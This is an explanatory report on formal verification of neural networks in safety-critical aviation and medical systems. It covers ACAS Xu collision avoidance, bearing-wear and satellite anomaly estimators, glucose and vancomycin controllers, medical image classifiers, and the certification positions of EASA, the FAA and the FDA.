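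### Following the whole encounter

None of the ten properties requires the aircraft to stay apart. In property 3, the two aircraft close at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. Even if one aircraft immediately follows the network's advice to turn strongly, it moves only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Aviation authorities usually define a near mid-air collision as two aircraft passing less than 500 feet apart horizontally at almost the same height. An aircraft can avoid an intruder at the same height only if it gets advisories many seconds earlier, in situations that property 3 does not cover.

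In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the networks in the closed loop. They first rounded the positions, headings and speeds to a grid, so the networks had finitely many possible inputs. Then they worked backwards from collisions to compute which earlier states could lead to them under the networks' advisories. If no encounter could start in one of these states, the rounded system would be safe. Where this proof failed, they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original, unrounded system also produced a collision.

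The analysis assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that only flew straight. Real encounters can be harder, so the collisions are strong evidence against these networks. Compressing the table into networks may not have caused the collisions, because the optimisation behind the table aimed to make them rare and may have left some possible. The networks also come from an early prototype, so the result is not direct evidence about later versions of ACAS Xu.

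Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about systems that combine continuous motion with separate decisions, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*. They started from a set of rules, already proved safe for unlimited time, that states which commands are allowed in each situation, and derived from it an input-output property for the network. If a verifier proves that the network always chooses an allowed command, the safety proof for the rules also applies to the network. The derived properties contain products and squares, because distances under acceleration grow with the square of time, so they built a verifier that divides such a property into simpler queries for existing tools.

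They applied the method to networks that advise an aircraft to climb or descend, rather than to turn as ACAS Xu does. They proved the networks safe for unlimited time in two scenarios. In others, the networks were unsafe, and the method listed every region of inputs where their advice was unsafe. Engineers can use this list to retrain the network or to hand control to another system in those regions.

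Both results suggest writing the system requirement first and deriving the network's property from it, as researchers did for the vancomycin controller. The ten original properties are still useful as quick checks that can expose a badly trained network, but satisfying them is poor evidence that a network prevents collisions.

Single-advisory checks have exposed faults in another avoidance network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that Collins Aerospace used the verifier Marabou to analyse a network from Boeing. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction at a dangerously short distance, below 2,750 metres, but it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. Collins also demonstrated a safeguard that predicts the paths of both aircraft and switches to a conventional backup planner if the network's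 plan looks unsafe. Engineers tested it with a deliberately defective network. The safeguard limits the harm a faulty network can do, but somebody must then verify the predictor, the switch and the backup planner.

### Networks that estimate bearing wear

Neural networks are easier to introduce in maintenance, because a mistake there does not immediately endanger a flight. Collins has trained three networks that estimate a mechanical bearing's remaining useful life from a series of sensor measurements. Airlines could then replace bearings when needed instead of at fixed intervals.

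The benchmark Collins supplied to VNN-COMP checks these networks for three kinds of property: robustness when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent, monotonicity when inputs shift by 5 to 20 per cent, and input-output rules, which Collins calls "if-then" properties. Monotonicity means, for example, that a measurement indicating more wear should not lengthen the predicted life.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17. The published totals do not separate the three kinds of property. A refuted monotonicity property would worry a maintenance engineer, but a refuted robustness property may only mean that the allowed change was too large, since the estimate probably should change if sixteen measurements change by 40 per cent.

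Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft in the European Union, used the same networks as the example in a joint project. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises the outcome, published in April 2023. The partners judged that formal methods can support several key certification objectives by assessing whether a trained network is stable, robust and consistent with its intended behaviour. Aviation engineers use "stability" for what verification researchers call local robustness. Cofer uses "robustness" only for inputs near the edge of the conditions a system is designed for.

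The partners used supporting statistical methods for data quality, another part of the case for approval, because a proof about a network does not establish that its training data were complete. They concluded that the tools need further development before they can handle networks with many inputs, and the report recommends no particular tool. The estimator they studied is used for maintenance on the ground, so ForMuLA is evidence that proofs can be useful in certification, but it is not a precedent for flight controls.

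### A satellite's reaction wheels

A satellite turns by speeding up or slowing down heavy spinning discs called reaction wheels. A wheel that fails in orbit can't be repaired, and its failure can end the mission. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) studies a program that detects early signs of failure from a wheel's speed and friction.

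A conventional part of the program first converts the measurements into histograms of sudden changes in friction. Two networks with ten ReLUs each then use the histograms to detect two types of anomaly, called C and D, and assign one of three urgency levels or none. Marabou can check any property of networks this small. The conventional part is the obstacle, because no available tool could compute every histogram that it might produce from noisy measurements.

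Longuet and colleagues therefore added noise to each series of measurements ten times. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each bar in the ten histograms, and used Marabou to check whether every histogram between these limits received the same label. In one case, with noise of only 0.5 per cent of the signal's range, Marabou found a histogram that changed an anomaly's urgency from level 1 to level 2.

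The proofs hold for all histograms within the recorded limits, but real noise can produce histograms outside them, so the result is not a proof for the whole program. The limits also include histograms that no noise would produce, so a counterexample may be impossible in practice. Using a hundred noisy copies instead of ten widened the limits by only about 2 per cent, which suggests that the limits are a reasonable estimate.

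The analysis still showed that losing up to half of the measurements barely changed the results for most classes. Scaling all measurements by more than 2 per cent often changed the urgency level, but much less often changed the decision on whether there was an anomaly. Strong Poisson noise could make the networks miss anomalies altogether.

Longuet and colleagues also looked for conditions on a histogram that guarantee a label without assuming anything about noise. They found such conditions for three of the anomaly C network's four labels, but for none of the anomaly D network's. For example, for anomaly C at level 1, every bar must stay below a fixed limit and a weighted sum of the bars must lie between 1.32 and 1.83. These conditions excluded 11 per cent of the known examples of that label. A satellite could in principle check such conditions on board and report which of its diagnoses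 a proof covers.

### Bounding the error on unseen inputs

A network that replaces a slow algorithm or a large table should give nearly the same answers as the original. Developers usually compare the two on test data, then statistically estimate the error on other inputs, called the generalisation error. Such estimates can mislead. EASA's *MLEAP*, a 2024 report on research into approving machine learning, warns that some measures used to bound this error are negatively correlated with how well a network generalises.

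*Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes how Collins proves a limit on the error instead. The method divides the input space into regions, and a verifier tries to prove that the error stays below a threshold everywhere in each one. If the correct answers in a region lie between 100 and 104 and the verifier proves that the network's output lies between 99 and 105, the error is at most 5. With a threshold of 3, the program would then split the region, obtain more data and try again.

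Collins applied the method to a network for an avionics function and proved the limit across the whole input space. The method suits networks with a few inputs of known range, such as those of ACAS Xu, but not networks that take camera images. It also needs a reliable set of correct answers to compare with the network's outputs. A network that accurately copies a table will also copy the table's mistakes, so such a proof would have ruled out collisions in ACAS Xu only if somebody had already shown that the table prevents them.

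### Learning assurance

In Europe, an applicant has to fit such evidence into what EASA calls learning assurance. This covers all the planned work done to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The trained network must meet its requirements, perform well on new data and withstand disturbances.

In 2020, EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean outlined a W-shaped process for developing neural networks for aircraft, and *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps. Developers collect and prepare data, plan the training, train the network and evaluate it on separate test data. They then convert it for the aircraft's computer, verify the converted version and independently check how they used the data. The W adds a second V to the V-shaped diagram of ordinary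 development, which runs from requirements down to code and back up through testing.

A proof can provide evidence about a network both after training and after the network is converted to run on the aircraft's hardware. Cima and colleagues stress that guarantees must still hold after conversion, so an applicant who verifies only the trained network must also show that the proof applies to the converted one.

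Bezzecchi and colleagues list further objectives, including measurable limits on the generalisation error. Clavière's method could supply such limits for a small network. EASA's guidance focuses on networks that are trained on labelled examples before use and that assist people or work with them. At first, EASA will not accept learned components at the two strictest assurance levels, A and B.

### The draft standard and the two authorities

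The planned common standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, would give applicants one process that both authorities could recognise. It was still a draft in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European committee working on it, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, with supporting documents and worked examples to follow in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected publication in mid-2026. They report that the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

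EASA is also preparing rules under task RMT.0742, which follows from the European Union's AI Act, and opened a consultation on a first proposal in November 2025. It has worried that ED-324 might arrive too late to support these rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual projects and has not prescribed detailed rules for machine learning. It objects that the draft of ED-324 focuses on how developers work and includes too little on evaluating the finished network. The FAA wants evidence of, for example, the network's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes. A verifier can compute bounds on both for a small network.

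One FAA project has already produced an agreement on what evidence to provide. Collins built a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function falls under level D, the lowest level that has any objectives. Collins described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing compliance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, that evidence did not include a formal proof.

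Both authorities permit a proof about a neural network as supporting evidence, but neither requires one or has accepted formal methods as a general way to meet its objectives. EASA is still exploring that step. An applicant who wants to use a proof therefore has to agree with the authority in advance which objective it will serve.

Cofer's 2023 proposal would give proofs a larger role. Black-box testing could be enough for level D. Networks with a few well-defined inputs could be approved up to level A if developers justify the absence of unintended behaviour by formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing. Approval of large vision networks would have to wait. The proposal is a better match for verifiers' capabilities than the current limits, which allow networks only at levels where testing is often enough. The authorities have yet to agree on how to approve networks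 at level A, where a proof would add most.

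## Verifying networks for medicine

Most medical networks in use analyse images for a doctor, who can reject the result. A few devices, such as automated insulin pumps, act on their own calculations, and a wrong output can harm a sleeping patient before anyone notices. A proof is most useful for these devices, but engineers know less about the patient than about any other part of the system. Cars of the same model all brake according to the same equations, whereas two patients can respond very differently to the same dose, and one patient's response can change after exercise or during an infection.

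The correct answer may also be in dispute. Two specialists may outline the same tumour differently, and a proof that small changes to a scan barely change the network's outline doesn't show which specialist was right. A doctor's review prevents harm from a network's error only if the doctor notices it, and no property of the network alone can guarantee that the doctor will.

### Properties that engineers can still write

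Some changes to an image have a known physical cause. VeriVITAL's *Medical Imaging*, a tutorial for the verifier NNV, gives formulas for sensor noise, uneven brightness in MRI scans and different contrast settings. A contrast setting γ raises each pixel value, which lies between 0 and 1, to the power γ. If γ can lie between 0.8 and 1.25, a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 becomes a value between 0.42 and 0.57. The verifier receives such a range for every pixel. As with the camera movements in the MetaRoom benchmark, these ranges also include images that could never occur.

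Monotonicity is a useful property to verify for risk scores. In a case from the 1990s, models trained on hospital records rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The records were accurate, but hospitals had treated the asthma patients more intensively. A model that learned this pattern would do well on test data but fail the property "asthma never lowers the risk". Engineers still need medical advice on which factors the property should cover, because some risks, such as those linked to body weight, rise at both ends of the scale.

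A fixed maximum dose needs no verifier, since a programmer can cap the network's output with one line of ordinary code. The more useful limits depend on the patient's state, for example

for every x: glucose below 70 mg/dL implies f(x) = 0.

### Predicting glucose for an artificial pancreas

An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, a controller and an insulin pump to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) verified a network that predicts glucose for such a controller but does not choose the dose. Its 36 inputs are an hour of glucose, insulin and meal readings taken every five minutes, and its six outputs are glucose predictions for the next half hour. It has two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

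On simulated patients, the network's typical prediction error was 3.03 mg/dL, well within the 12 mg/dL limit the researchers had set. Yet the network violated every physiological property they first tested. They concluded that high precision does not show that a predictor is correct. The data support this, because only 0.11 per cent of the samples showed dangerously low glucose, so the average error barely reflects the network's accuracy on the readings that matter most.

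Some of the properties were also wrong. One was meant to express the delay before insulin takes effect. Its formula requires the last prediction after a dose to lie between 70 and 180 and all five earlier ones to lie outside that range. Even a perfect predictor would violate it for a patient whose glucose stays at a healthy 120.

Bagheri and colleagues then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error. They also checked a larger network, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. The table shows five of the results.

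| Event | Glucose readings | Required prediction after 30 minutes | Small network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin at the start of the hour | 212–230 | at most 230 | violated | proved |
| Insulin at the end of the hour | 212–222 | below 220 | proved | violated |
| Meal at the end of the hour | exactly 180 | above 210 | violated | proved |
| Meal at the end of the hour | exactly 180 | above 200 | proved | proved |
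| Meal at the end of the hour | 180–183 | above 200 | violated | proved |

In the last two rows, the property proved for the small network had a counterexample once the readings were allowed to vary by 3 mg/dL, and real glucose sensors are often wrong by more than that. The proofs have little medical significance because the thresholds were based on what the networks could satisfy, not on advice from doctors. On the larger network, the verifier Marabou took 16 days to check another property, a limit on how fast predicted glucose can change.

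Commercial systems may not need this kind of proof. Bagheri and colleagues counted four on the market in 2022, and one, Tandem's Control-IQ, predicted glucose with a simple linear formula that an engineer can read.

### What the vancomycin proof assumes

The vancomycin controller of Sirman and colleagues does choose doses, and its proof covers any number of them. It works because in their equations the peak that a dose adds to the blood concentration is proportional to the dose. If c is the present concentration, f(c) the dose and k the rise per milligram, the network has to satisfy

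c + k·f(c) ≤ safe limit.

Suppose the limit is 40 milligrams per litre, c is 30 and each milligram of the dose adds 0.02. The dose can then be at most 500 milligrams. The proof requires enough time between doses for each one to pass its peak. The concentration from earlier doses is then already falling when the next dose is due, so the same inequality keeps the concentration within the limit after every later dose.

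At the limit, the only safe dose is zero, but this network always outputs slightly more than zero. Above 99 per cent of the limit, the property therefore requires a dose below a tiny threshold, and the proof treats any such dose as zero.

The proof covers patients aged 18 to 89 who weigh 50 to 100 kilograms, with a temperature of 36.5 to 40 °C and a white blood cell count of 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre. People with severe infections can fall outside these ranges, and a device would have to detect this and stop relying on the network. The total in the printed theorem includes only the doses that the network gives and omits any drug already in the blood, even though that drug affects the first dose. The theorem is therefore safest to apply to a patient who has none of the drug in their blood at the start.

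The equations describe a drug that the patient swallows, but hospitals give vancomycin for severe infections through a drip because the gut absorbs very little of it. A pharmacist would notice this mismatch, but no verifier or proof assistant could have detected it.

### X-rays, skin photographs and kidney scans

In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Aghdam checked networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays or sort skin lesions into seven classes. The images measure only 28 by 28 pixels. Accuracy was about 83 per cent for pneumonia and 69 to 71 per cent for skin lesions. They compared ordinary pixel noise, which varies each pixel independently, with a brightness shift, which changes all pixels by the same amount.

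Marabou and α,β-CROWN were run on the same 320 problems and gave no conflicting results. Marabou did not decide 71 of the problems within its two-minute limit. α,β-CROWN decided 68 of these, finding 62 counterexamples and six proofs.

DiSanto and Aghdam report that brightness shifts expose worse failures than pixel noise. For the convolutional pneumonia network, the verifiers returned 23 counterexamples for brightness and one for noise. But the brightness tests allowed shifts of up to 5 or 10 steps on the 255-step scale, while the noise tests allowed only up to 3 or 5. A brightness shift of 5 is a special case of noise of up to 5, so it cannot change a decision proven to hold under that noise. The larger shift of 10 probably explains most of the difference.

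Each setting used 20 images. Even if a verifier proved the network robust on all 20, this would show with 95 per cent confidence only that it is robust on at least 86 per cent of similar images. Le and Cao name medical imaging among the fields where verification research often omits such confidence intervals.

Segmentation networks, which mark every point of a scan that belongs to an organ, are much harder to verify because they label thousands of points at once. Johnson, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Neural Network Verification in Medical Imaging Analysis*, therefore made defining robustness for these networks a project goal. Stuart and Duggirala (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars*, propose one measure, the number of points whose label can change divided by the number of points in the organ.

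Researchers trained a network to find kidneys in three-dimensional scans and verified it with a version of star sets. To make verification possible, they shrank the scans to 32 points in each direction, which left fewer than 180 points for the kidney. The network still had about 460,000 ReLUs. In one test, they simulated beam hardening, an X-ray effect that makes the middle of a scan too dark. On one scan, the simulated darkening changed the labels of 25 points, a third of the kidney, and some of the errors appeared in layers of the scan that had not been darkened.

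These queries cover less than their names suggest. The beam-hardening query darkened the centre by 50 to 51 units on a scale of 255, so it checked only a one-unit range around an already altered scan. Running the network on that scan would have revealed nearly the same errors. When Stuart and Duggirala widened the range to 50 to 150 units, the computer ran out of memory on all three scans. Their "darkening" test reduced a point of brightness 200 to between 0 and 1, which almost erased it.

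The queries that finished took between 44 minutes and 159 hours, and others did not finish within a week. Stuart and Duggirala want to verify networks on scans with 512 points in each direction, which have 4,096 times as many points as the scans tested. For large lung X-ray networks, Tumlin and colleagues resort to guarantees that hold only with a stated probability.

### Certifying confidence

A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 90 per cent" may act differently from one who reads "pneumonia, 60 per cent". A network is well calibrated if it is right in about 90 per cent of the cases to which it gives 90 per cent confidence. Local robustness doesn't ensure that a network stays well calibrated, because a small change to an image can change the confidence without changing the diagnosis.

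Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to limit the damage. They sort images into bins by confidence and calculate for each bin

largest calibration error = measured error + sampling allowance + L·R.

R is the size of the allowed change to the image, and L is an estimate of how fast the confidence can change. If a bin holds 200 images, the sampling allowance is about 0.096. With a measured error of 0.04, L = 1.5 and R = 0.1, the limit is 0.04 + 0.096 + 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.286. If the average confidence is 90 per cent, the accuracy could then be as low as 61 per cent.

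On eight medical image collections, the limit held for 90 to 99 per cent of the bins in tests with vision transformers under noise and attacks. Limits from simpler methods held for less than half. However, for the two smaller transformers, the limit was on average 0.32 to 0.50 away from the measured error. Limits this loose are less useful, since even a worthless limit of 1 would hold for every bin. On three collections whose test images differed from the earlier ones, the limit held less often, and for an older type of network it sometimes held for only 23 per cent of the bins.

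The result is also not a sound proof, because Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the gradient at each image, and the confidence may change faster a short distance away. The sampling allowance covers chance differences between groups of images, but not the accuracy lost when an attack changes the network's answers. The method is better understood as a stress test that uses a formula, and Fillioux and colleagues call it an exploratory first step.

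### A certificate that passes while the task fails

Brain-computer interfaces translate brain signals into commands for devices such as a wheelchair or a prosthetic hand. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested EEGNet, a network with 2,484 weights and biases, on recordings from electrodes on nine people's scalps. The network had to recognise which of four movements a person was imagining. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time on unaltered signals, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. An attack of size 0.25 lowered its accuracy by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34 per cent, even though the network passed its robustness certificate for all nine people.

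The certificate states that if the signal changes by at most ε, the network's outputs change by at most L·ε. L is an upper limit on the network's sensitivity, which Bindra calculated by multiplying the limits for each layer. Unless L is miscalculated, the statement is true of every network by definition, so passing is no evidence that a network's decisions are stable.

A useful certificate, like those of Tobler and Murray, compares the movement with the margin, the correct answer's lead:

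margin > √2·L·ε.

The factor √2 allows for one output falling while the other rises. Suppose L is 100 and ε is 0.25. The outputs can then move by up to 25, and the margin must exceed about 35. If the margin is 2, only the first certificate passes. Bindra calculated both, and the margin test certified no decision for any attack size above zero.

The robustness proof therefore held, but it covered a weaker property than the one that mattered, and the weaker property had a reassuring name. Readers of a safety file can easily confuse the two, because they may see "certificate valid" without the formula. Bindra also presents the gap as independent of the network's design, because two conventional decoding methods lost 24 and 33 points under the same attack. Those methods had no certificate, so their losses show only that the task is fragile.

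Bindra recommends reporting a certificate together with results from the margin test, deliberate attacks and disturbances that real equipment produces. These disturbances may matter most to patients. Strong random noise cut EEGNet's accuracy by 31 points, about as much as a deliberate attack, and losing a tenth of the electrode channels cut it by 16. Shifting the signal slightly in time reduced accuracy by less than two points. As a control, Bindra trained the network on shuffled labels, and its accuracy fell to 22 per cent, which confirms that the original had learned real patterns in the data.

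Two further checks cover harms that no robustness property does. The first is whether the network's internal values preserve the brain signal. Training that improved the signal's shape over time made its frequency content worse. The second concerns privacy. A simple program used the internal values of a different network, trained to recognise emotions, to identify which of 15 people a recording came from. It was correct 48 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent by chance.

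### A filter for medical questions

A chatbot that should not give medical advice needs to recognise when someone asks for it. The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP contains a small network with 128 hidden neurons for this task, and another that recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The property requires the small network to give the same answer for every set of 30 numbers in a box around those of known sentences.

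A counterexample to this property is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A patient may also phrase the same question in a way that produces numbers outside the box the proof covers. Nobody has verified the language model that produces the numbers, so the proofs cover only the last and smallest part of the filter.

### What regulators ask for

No medical device is publicly known to have reached the market based on a formal proof about its neural network. Manufacturers do not publish their full applications, so an unpublished case is possible, but neither American nor European rules require such a proof.

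In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, test it on independent data and across patient groups, manage its risks and plan how to monitor it in use. For infusion pumps, Bagheri and colleagues point to an older FDA recommendation to submit an assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. A proved dose limit would fit into such an argument alongside clinical results and tests of the pump and sensor.

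The FDA also lets manufacturers get its agreement in advance for future changes to a network, including retraining, if they specify a plan for testing the new version. If a manufacturer relies on a proof, the plan should include a new proof for the retrained network.

In the European Union, medical devices already need a clinical evaluation under device law. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, as most diagnostic and treatment software does. The duties could still change for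 these devices, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to regulate medical AI mainly through device law.
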